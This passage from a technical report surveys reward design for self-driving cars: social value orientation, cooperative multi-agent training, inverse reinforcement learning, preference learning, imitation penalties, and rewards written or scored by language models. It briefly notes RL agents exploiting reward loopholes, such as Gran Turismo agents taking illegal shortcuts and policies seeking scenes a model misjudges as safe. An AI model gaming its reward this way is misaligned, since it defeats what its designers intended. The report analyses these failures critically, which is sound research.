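| Each treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.000 |
| All respond to one another, at 0° | 0.947 |
| Each has the fixed angle that fits the merge best | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that the program updates during the merge | 0.753 |

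Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% reduction in squared error. About 5% came from letting the drivers respond to one another, and estimating the angle lowered the remaining error by about 20%. In terms of distance, the full reduction is about 13%.

The updated angle did better than the best fixed one, which suggests that the angle describes a driver's current manoeuvre more than the driver's personality. In one merge, a driver first seemed selfish, then dropped back to let another car in, and seemed selfish again when closing the gap behind that car. Merging drivers were also more competitive on average than the drivers around them, perhaps because their lane was about to end.

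Schwarting and colleagues used the angles to predict what drivers would do and plan around them, and did not train a policy on a shared reward. In a simulated merge, the estimate of a driver's angle was unreliable until the two cars had to react to each other. A car can therefore learn little about a driver's willingness to yield until it already needs that information.

### Altruistic agents among simulated drivers

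In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the combined reward in a simulated motorway merge. The trained cars all had the same angle and shared information with one another. The traffic also included simulated human drivers with different angles, who couldn't communicate with the trained cars. The goal was to let a vehicle merge safely while all vehicles covered as much distance as possible.

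Altruistic agents led to more successful merges than selfish ones, and traffic flow and safety improved overall. Some altruistic cars did worse individually, for example because they slowed down to open a gap. The best angle was between fully selfish and fully altruistic, and *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

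Toghi and colleagues' task strongly favoured altruism, because they designed it so that a safe merge required all the trained cars to cooperate. The experiment shows that a shared reward can produce this cooperation, but not how often such cooperation is necessary in ordinary traffic. They also question whether models of human drivers remain accurate around automated cars, because people drive differently near such cars. This doubt also applies to the simulated drivers in their own experiment.

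The total can also rise even when the benefits are unfairly distributed. In one situation that Toghi and colleagues describe, two automated cars slow down a human driver, who hasn't agreed to this, so that another human driver can reach an exit.

### Coordinated Policy Optimization

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained all the vehicles in a scene together. Each car's own reward consists of progress towards its destination and a reward or penalty when its drive ends. The others' reward is the average of this reward over vehicles within 10 metres. The method, CoPO, also learns the angle, adjusting it to raise the average reward of all the cars.

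The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, averaged over eight training runs. In the third column, each car had a random angle close to 0°.

| Scene | Own reward only | Random angle near 0° | Neighbours' reward only | Learned angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
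| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 59.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

The largest gain, 18.5 points, was at the intersection, which had no traffic lights. Cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked one another, while CoPO cars learned to yield. But more than half of the gain also appeared with angles that averaged zero, so counting neighbours' rewards may not explain all of it. The difference at the roundabout is small enough to be due to chance.

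Every car ran the same policy, so the success rate covers the ego vehicle and the others together. It can't show whether a considerate car would lose time to inconsiderate ones.

Peng and colleagues also tried giving each car the average reward of every vehicle in the scene. No car reached its destination in any of the five scenes. They attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one car's behaviour with the average reward. With 40 cars, one car earning an extra point raises the average by only 0.025.

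A small radius makes this connection easier to learn, but it can miss the people affected. Ten metres may be enough at a crowded junction. At 20 metres per second, a car covers that distance in half a second, so in the motorway example the radius would exclude at least four of the five delayed drivers. A wider radius would include them, but also many cars that the merge didn't affect.

### Counting only the delay a car causes

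Economists avoid this problem by using marginal cost, which in traffic is the extra delay that one more vehicle causes. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models congestion at a bottleneck and combines a car's own delay with this cost, using the same cosine and sine weights. In the merging example, the marginal cost is 15 seconds no matter how many unaffected cars are nearby. A simulator could estimate it by running the same scene twice, once with the merge and once without.

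*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) tested a reward that includes a car's marginal cost to other travellers. The cars used it to learn which route to take, not how to steer or brake. The simulation had 111 travellers on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, each with three possible routes. Ten of the simulated human drivers switched to automated cars, which learned their routes over 300 rounds. Including the marginal cost in the reward reduced the average travel time both for all travellers and for the ten automated cars.

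The automated cars gained from a less selfish reward, probably in part because they also delay one another. If five of them choose the same narrow road, each slows the other four, and a reward that includes this delay encourages them to spread out. The group's gain doesn't mean that all ten cars arrived sooner.

A designer can also measure the traffic as a whole. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) gives each car at an intersection seven reward terms for its own crossing, including one for yielding, and adds a term for how quickly the intersection clears and how long its queues grow. The traffic term doesn't require knowing what any driver wants. But every car receives the same value whatever it contributed, so the problem of assigning credit remains.

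Rewards that measure all traffic can also be misdesigned. In their merging experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for the average speed of all cars, but the agents still kept some cars off the motorway.

### A crossing game with human partners

The agents that Toghi, Peng and their colleagues trained drove only among simulated vehicles. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, studied real people playing a simple computer game. One player controls a car and the other a pedestrian, using two keys to change speed. Both try to cross the same spot. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every speed change. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the car's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

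Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games among 96 people and compared those that went smoothly with those that didn't. In smooth games, the outcome became clear early, one player went ahead while the other held back, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first.

They also calculated each player's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, throughout the game. In smooth games, the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower sum meant both players were racing, and a higher sum meant both were holding back. But they calculated the angles from movement, not from what the players valued. If the formula used only the distance each player had covered, the angles would always add up to exactly 90°. The sum therefore shows whether the players together are moving faster or slower than average. This is useful for detecting a race or a standoff, but it doesn't measure concern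 for the other person.

Yang and colleagues wrote their three findings into instructions for a large language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained small policies to copy its decisions and tested these against people. Together, the policy with the new instructions and its human partner scored nearly four times as high as a human paired with a policy that had only a description of the game, and 43% higher than two human players.

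The new policy's combined score was only 12% higher than the score from a much simpler instruction, to put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first. That puts the simple instruction about 28% above human pairs. Much of the improvement over human pairs may therefore come from avoiding crashes, which the game penalizes heavily.

These results concern instructions, but Yang and colleagues also report that their principles helped reinforcement learning agents when used only as reward terms, while agents trained on the game's own points did poorly. These findings support adding social terms to a reward, at least in a game where each player can only speed up or slow down.

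### Pedestrians and hidden goals

Few of these rewards include people outside cars, but the one in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) combines the car's objective with a pedestrian's so that the car yields when necessary. Angles between 0° and 90° set the weight of each objective.

Such a term works only if the simulated pedestrian can react. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the car can't delay them and adding their delay to the reward would change nothing. The learning pedestrians and cyclists in SHRED could wait or turn back, so a reward could measure how the car affects them.

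The designer also has to specify what other road users want. A simulator has data on every road user's destination, but *SocialDriveGen* argues that a real driver generally can't observe another driver's goal. The paper therefore limits altruism to the other person's safety and comfort, which a driver can infer from distances, speeds and braking.

The reward is used only in training, so a trained policy doesn't need to calculate anyone's reward on the road, but it still has to act well towards people whose intentions it can't observe. If it trains among simulated pedestrians who always want to cross, with a reward that counts their waiting time, it may stop for someone who is only waiting for a bus. A reward based on forced braking avoids this mistake, but it doesn't count a pedestrian who gives up on crossing because the car looks unlikely to stop.

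### When a considerate car lets everyone in

A car that always gives way encourages other drivers to take advantage of it. Suppose each driver who cuts in gains two seconds and delays the ego vehicle by one. At 45°, the ego vehicle's reward rises each time because the other driver gains more time than the ego vehicle loses. After ten cut-ins, the ego vehicle is ten seconds late, and letting the next driver in would still increase its reward.

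If a cut-in delays the ego vehicle and five cars behind it by a second each, they lose six seconds in total, while the driver cutting in gains two. A reward that adds up all these effects at 45° favours closing the gap. A reward that counts only the driver cutting in, or only vehicles within a few metres, still favours yielding while a queue forms behind. On an empty road, even the complete sum does not discourage exploitation.

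Schwarting and colleagues suggest adjusting the car's angle to the situation, for example making it more competitive during a merge. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) caps the angle at 45°, so the car never values another driver's outcome above its own. In the example above, an angle below about 27° would stop the ten cut-ins, because the car's own delay would outweigh the other driver's gain. A 45° cap alone would not stop them, because each cut-in still raises the reward at 45°.

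*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It estimated what drivers gain and lose from recorded lane changes, then simulated how their behaviour would change over repeated encounters. In the simulation, both automated cars and human drivers became more cooperative, whatever the share of automated cars. Because the drivers' responses were simulated, the study doesn't show what people would do once they recognised a car that always yields. Yang's game doesn't show this either, because the people who supplied its data never knew who their partners were.

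Distelzweig and colleagues tested their aggressive, normal and cautious policies for controlling the ego vehicle among rule-based cars. The cautious policy reached its goal least often and collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic provokes risky situations. None of these policies took other drivers' rewards into account, but an altruistic car that yields too readily could create the same risks.

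There is a little evidence from public roads. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the automated car in 57% of cases. They say many of these crashes happened because the automated car did something unexpected. MIT News says only that excessive caution may be the reason. The percentage alone isn't enough to establish that the automated cars' behavior caused the crashes, because that would also require knowing how often people rear-end human drivers in similar traffic.

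### Who goes first

Sharing a reward reduces cars' incentive to race, but it doesn't determine which car should go first. In Yang's game, the two players' scores total 150 before deductions for speed changes, whichever player crosses first. Two players at 45° therefore have a strong reason to avoid a crash but no reason to prefer either order unless it requires fewer speed changes, so they still need a convention for who goes first.

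When Yang and colleagues paired policies with copies of themselves, those without the principle about who has the advantage scored lower, because nothing led the two copies to take different roles. Human drivers often use right of way to decide who goes first, but the self-play cars that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu decided this without regard to the stop line.

More training doesn't necessarily help a self-play policy deal with other kinds of drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their simple-reward policy repeatedly during 100 billion steps of training. It caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate among rule-based cars stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. A reward with more terms produced an even larger gap. Neither reward counted other drivers' outcomes, so these results don't show whether counting them would narrow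 or widen the gap.

Peng and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing some of the cars in their scenes with cars that followed fixed rules. At the tollgate, with a quarter of the cars replaced, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6% for agents trained on their own reward, but only from 86.1% to 85.7% for CoPO. In the parking lot, with three quarters replaced, CoPO did worse, at 38.5% compared with 49.7%. Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's general robustness to the random variation in its angles during training, which exposed each car to neighbours with different priorities.

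*Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) also deliberately varies how strongly the surrounding drivers prioritise maintaining their speed, while keeping the ego vehicle's reward weight fixed. The ego vehicle therefore has to adapt to both patient and aggressive traffic, which makes it harder to rely on a single driving convention. But the surrounding drivers still differ only in ways the designer chose, and a real driver may follow a convention that none of them learned.

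## Rewards learned from human driving, human preferences and language models

Recordings of human driving contain many of the conventions that simulated traffic lacks. Researchers have used these recordings, people's judgements of driving, and the general knowledge in language models to replace some or all of a hand-written reward.

### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. For driving, the algorithm looks for reward weights under which the recorded drives score close to the highest achievable total. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. An algorithm could learn how a typical driver balances speed and safety from recordings of earlier merges.

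People don't always choose the best option, so the method needs a rule for how often they choose another. A popular one, called maximum entropy, makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(trajectory) = exp(G(trajectory)) / (sum of exp(G) over all candidate trajectories)

Suppose a driver is catching up with a slow lorry and has three possible plans. The reward gives 0.1 points per metre of progress and subtracts w points for each second spent too close to the lorry. The last three columns give each plan's probability for different values of w.

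| Plan | Progress | Time too close | w = 0.3 | w = 0.8 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed | 60 m | 4 s | 34% | 9% | 0% |
| Ease off | 55 m | 1 s | 51% | 61% | 38% |
| Brake hard | 40 m | 0 s | 15% | 30% | 62% |

If the recorded driver eased off, a penalty of about 0.8 makes that choice most probable. A much smaller penalty makes holding speed too likely, and a much larger one makes hard braking too likely. Given thousands of recorded decisions, the algorithm picks the weights that make the whole set most probable.

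A real car has countless possible trajectories, so nobody can compute the sum in the formula exactly. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates it from a sample of trajectories that a vehicle could plausibly follow. The method predicted human paths in recorded traffic more accurately than three other algorithms.

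### A learned score on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues used the maximum entropy formula to train DriveIRL, a planner they tested on public roads (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the planned route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written filter removes the unsafe ones. A trajectory passes if the car could follow it for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s² and stay 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². A small neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

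The researchers trained and tested the network on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well. They chose what the score could depend on, including time-to-collision, jerk, the speed limit, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. The network learned how to score each quantity and how much weight to give it. In simulation, removing time-to-collision raised the collision measure from 0.001 to 0.055.

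Small errors in copying human driving can also be dangerous. The human's exact path is usually not among the generated trajectories, so training uses the closest one. When the researchers allowed potentially unsafe substitutes, the collision measure rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Most takeovers happened where the test rules required them, for example at construction zones. Without the filter, the safety driver also took over twice because of undesired behaviour. The car drove itself for about 16 miles (25 km) in total, which is enough to show that a car using a learned score can handle cut-ins and dense traffic, but far too little to estimate a crash rate.

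### What recordings leave undetermined

Several reward functions can explain the same driving equally well, which researchers call the identifiability problem. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) quotes Arora and Doshi's statement that finding the reward that best explains the observations is "essentially ill-posed".

The collision penalty is especially hard to determine because recordings contain almost no crashes. The lorry example could include a fourth plan, in which the car hits the lorry and has a return of 5 before the collision penalty. With w = 0.8 and a penalty of 10, the formula predicts this crash about once in 27,000 such decisions, so a large crash-free data set would be evidence against that penalty. With a penalty of 20, it predicts the crash about once in 590 million decisions. DriveIRL's data set, with 182,032 clips, is too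 small to distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 1,000.

At 0.1 points per metre, a crash penalty of 20 equals 200 metres of progress, and a penalty of 1,000 equals 10 kilometres. In the invented reward from the start of this report, a penalty of 20 was too small to make crashing score worse than staying parked. Recording more crashes would help less than it seems, because people usually crash by mistake and the formula would treat those crashes as partly intended.

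Clips of equal length hide another difference. DriveIRL's training clips each cover ten seconds of future driving. Adding 0.5 points per second to a reward raises the return of every ten-second plan by 5 points, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But whole drives differ in length, so the same addition changes how they compare:

| Drive | Invented reward | With 0.5 points per second added |
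| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed trip (100 s) | 70 | 120 |
| Crash halfway (50 s) | 15 | 40 |
| Parked car (200 s) | −40 | 60 |

The addition moves the parked car from 55 points below the crash to 20 points above it, although both rewards explain the clips equally well. A designer who wants to train an agent on whole trips needs other evidence to choose between the rewards, such as recordings of trips that vary in length, or people's judgements.

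### Learning from choices between drives

In preference learning, people compare drives instead of demonstrating them. The usual formula applies the exponential rule to two candidates:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

Suppose drive A takes 100 seconds and includes one hard stop, while drive B takes 110 seconds and is smooth. The reward subtracts 0.2 points per second and 1 point for a hard stop, so A's return is −21 and B's is −22. The formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If 70% of them choose B instead, B's return should exceed A's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The penalty for a hard stop should then be about 2.85 points, which equals about 14 seconds of delay.

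People can safely judge simulated crashes, as they did in the Reasonable Crowd study, so their choices can supply information that recordings lack. But if everyone rejects the crash, raising the collision penalty always improves the formula's fit, so the data give only a lower limit on the penalty. Such choices also don't show how much risk people accept. To show that, people would have to choose between trips with different risks, such as a ten-minute trip with a crash risk of two in a million and a twelve-minute trip with a risk of one in a million. If someone finds these trips equally good and time is valued at 0.2 points per second, the implied collision penalty is 24 million points. People may find it hard to give reliable answers about risks this small.

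Collecting human preferences is expensive. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues that used human feedback to improve a model already trained on recorded driving. It also cites a 2025 method by Tian and Goel that extracts preferences from the recordings to avoid the cost of human annotation. These preferences may still provide little information about crashes, because the recordings contain so few.

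Choices have another advantage over demonstrations, because people may not want a car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated route. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs.

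The students typically preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to believe that they drove in the style they preferred, but the style they thought was theirs correlated little with how they had actually driven. A reward inferred from their driving would therefore have produced a more aggressive car than they wanted. The sample was small and young, and a classroom projection screen can't reproduce how braking feels, so the result is better evidence that preferred and actual driving styles can differ than of how much they differ.

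### Restraining a hand-written reward with human data

Human data can also improve driving without changing the reward. In this approach, the designer keeps a short hand-written reward and adds a separate penalty for driving unlike people. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy at Waymo to maximise

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the recorded human actions

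where λ sets the weight of imitation. Their reward has two terms. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the loss grows as the gap shrinks. Nothing in the reward mentions progress, comfort or traffic law, which the policy has to pick up from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is relative to the human driver's.

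| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in the full test set | Route progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Combining the two reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better imitation method. On the full test set, that imitation method had slightly fewer failures than the combination, but the difference was within the spread between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance, which gave it fewer opportunities to fail. However, Lu and colleagues attributed 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined policy to replayed cars hitting the ego vehicle after it left its recorded path. Adding a small reward for progress made the car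 cover considerably more distance without a major loss of safety.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination to train a policy that drives from camera images in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. They argue that recordings consist mostly of ordinary driving, so policies trained to imitate them are not sensitive enough to collisions. Their policy's collision rate was a third that of the imitation methods they compared. Two of the four penalties in the reward apply when the car strays too far from the human driver's position or heading, so here the reward also uses human data.

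### The difference between a learned reward and an imitation penalty

SPACeR, a method developed by Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, trains self-play policies with a learned reward and an imitation penalty. A reference model trained on human driving estimates how likely a person would be to take each action, and the learned reward is the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the reference model's and is zero when they are identical.

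Suppose people in some situation go first 60% of the time and yield 40%. A policy that always goes first gets an average learned reward of ln(0.6) = −0.51, while one that copies the human mixture gets −0.67. The reward alone therefore favours always going first. The KL penalty is 0.51 for always going first and zero for copying the mixture, so it favours driving that varies as much as people's does.

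A designer can use an inferred reward to rank unrecorded drives and to train new agents. An imitation penalty only keeps a particular policy close to observed behaviour. It is unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover, so the hand-written reward has to guide the policy there.

On Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without human data and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The policy also did not need a reward for reaching its goal. But the benchmark measures resemblance to recorded driving, which SPACeR's training directly encourages, so its higher score than self-play is weaker evidence of safety.

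### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data an imitation penalty needs. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a policy to imitate a small set of recordings, then trained a second policy by self-play, penalising it for differing from the first. Self-play lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and training took 15 hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

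They tested the policies in 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
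| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With thirty minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the 1.6% rate of an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. But the car also left the road more than twice as often, so the success rate hardly changed.

The car's driving style changed more. Without human data, it reached its goal in 38 steps on average, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. With human data, it took 64 steps, which was closer to the human drivers' pace. Its crashes were also milder, with 2% involving a speed change above 15 mph, compared with 23% without human data.

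The 30 minutes cover only the driving that the policy imitated. The method needs more real-world data than that, because the simulator's maps, starting positions and goals also came from Waymo's recordings. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test the policies with live human drivers, and they leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

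### Language models that write rewards

A language model can also turn a written description into a reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of variables from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and told it to design rewards for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions as code. A filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data, and the formula for pairwise choices converted these comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote feedback for the next round.

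In the final test, which did not use the AI judge, each agent started last against 19 of the game's built-in opponents and raced for four laps. Ma and colleagues compared the results with those of a skilled human player and GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole design process ten times for each method.

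| Method | Stayed within the limits | Beat GT Sophy's average place | Best agent's distance to the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system without human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | | | 318 m |
| Human player | | | 549 m |

The system could match or beat an expert-designed reward, but usually didn't. Human feedback helped most with keeping the agents within the rules. The distances somewhat overstate how well the generated rewards performed because they come from the best of ten attempts. The test also covered only one car on one track, and its results exclude the best and worst quarters of each agent's races, which could hide rare but serious misconduct.

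Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers limited time off the track. Generated rewards can therefore have the same kind of loopholes as hand-written ones. The two limits would also miss unsporting driving that involves neither contact nor leaving the track, such as forcing an opponent to brake.

To check the AI judge, GPT-4.1, ten people who knew the game chose between two agents at a time. They agreed with one another on 79% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74%. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video, so it relied heavily on the driving data. The researchers used these choices only to evaluate the judge, not to train the agents.

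The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the other rewards' weights to match the best one, those rewards became almost perfectly correlated with it. GPT-4o was good at listing plausible reward terms, but balancing them still took repeated training and selection, much like tuning by hand.

### Language models that score driving

Other methods use a model to score the driving directly. In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues use a model trained on images and text to measure how closely an overhead image of the traffic matches each written description of desirable or undesirable driving. The result becomes part of the reward. When a detector finds something critical to safety, a larger model uses several frames to describe the danger.

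The larger models take half a second to two seconds to respond, which is too slow to control a car, so DriveVLM-RL uses them only in training. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed in CARLA was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest similar method. The models can also misinterpret a scene, and a policy may learn during training to seek out situations that a model wrongly scores as safe.

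A scored reward can also favour standing still, as the nearly motionless LORD agent described earlier showed.

### Checking learned rewards with three drives

The calculations used for published rewards also work for learned ones, because they need only the returns of a completed trip, a crash and a parked car. A designer can simulate all three and score them with the learned reward, even if it is a neural network whose weights no one can interpret. If the network learned from short clips, the designer also has to check that its scores make sense when added up over a whole trip.

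The test shows that the hybrids rely on imitation of human driving to get the car moving. In the reward by Lu and colleagues, a car parked well away from other vehicles and the road edge scores zero, the highest possible return. In RAD, a car that stays at the start of the recorded path also scores the maximum of zero, because the position penalty uses the nearest point on that path. Both rewards rank the parked car above a crash, but neither gives the car an incentive to set off.

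The reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues passes the first test because it gives +1 for arriving, 0 for parking and −1 for crashing. Without discounting, and if a crash ends the drive, driving and parking score equally when half of the trips succeed. On 100-metre trips, that means about one collision every 150 metres. The trained policy crashes far less often, since avoiding a crash still earns more reward, but driving would score higher than parking long before the car was safe.

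DriveIRL's score can penalize a crash only up to a fixed maximum, however severe the crash is, because its network limits each feature's contribution to between −1 and 1 before multiplying it by a learned weight. A large enough gain on the other features could therefore outweigh a crash. The hand-written filter reduces this risk by removing plans that it predicts will end in a collision.

A reward for driving like people can score a crash higher than an unusual escape. SPACeR subtracts 0.75 points for a collision. Suppose the learned reward has a weight of 0.1, and avoiding a collision takes five decisions that each have a probability of 1% under the reference model. The escape then loses 2.3 points. Driving on into the collision loses 1.1 points, made up of 0.35 for five ordinary decisions with a probability of 50% each and 0.75 for the collision. A good reference model would give the escape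 a higher probability when a crash is imminent, but it has few recorded emergencies to learn from.
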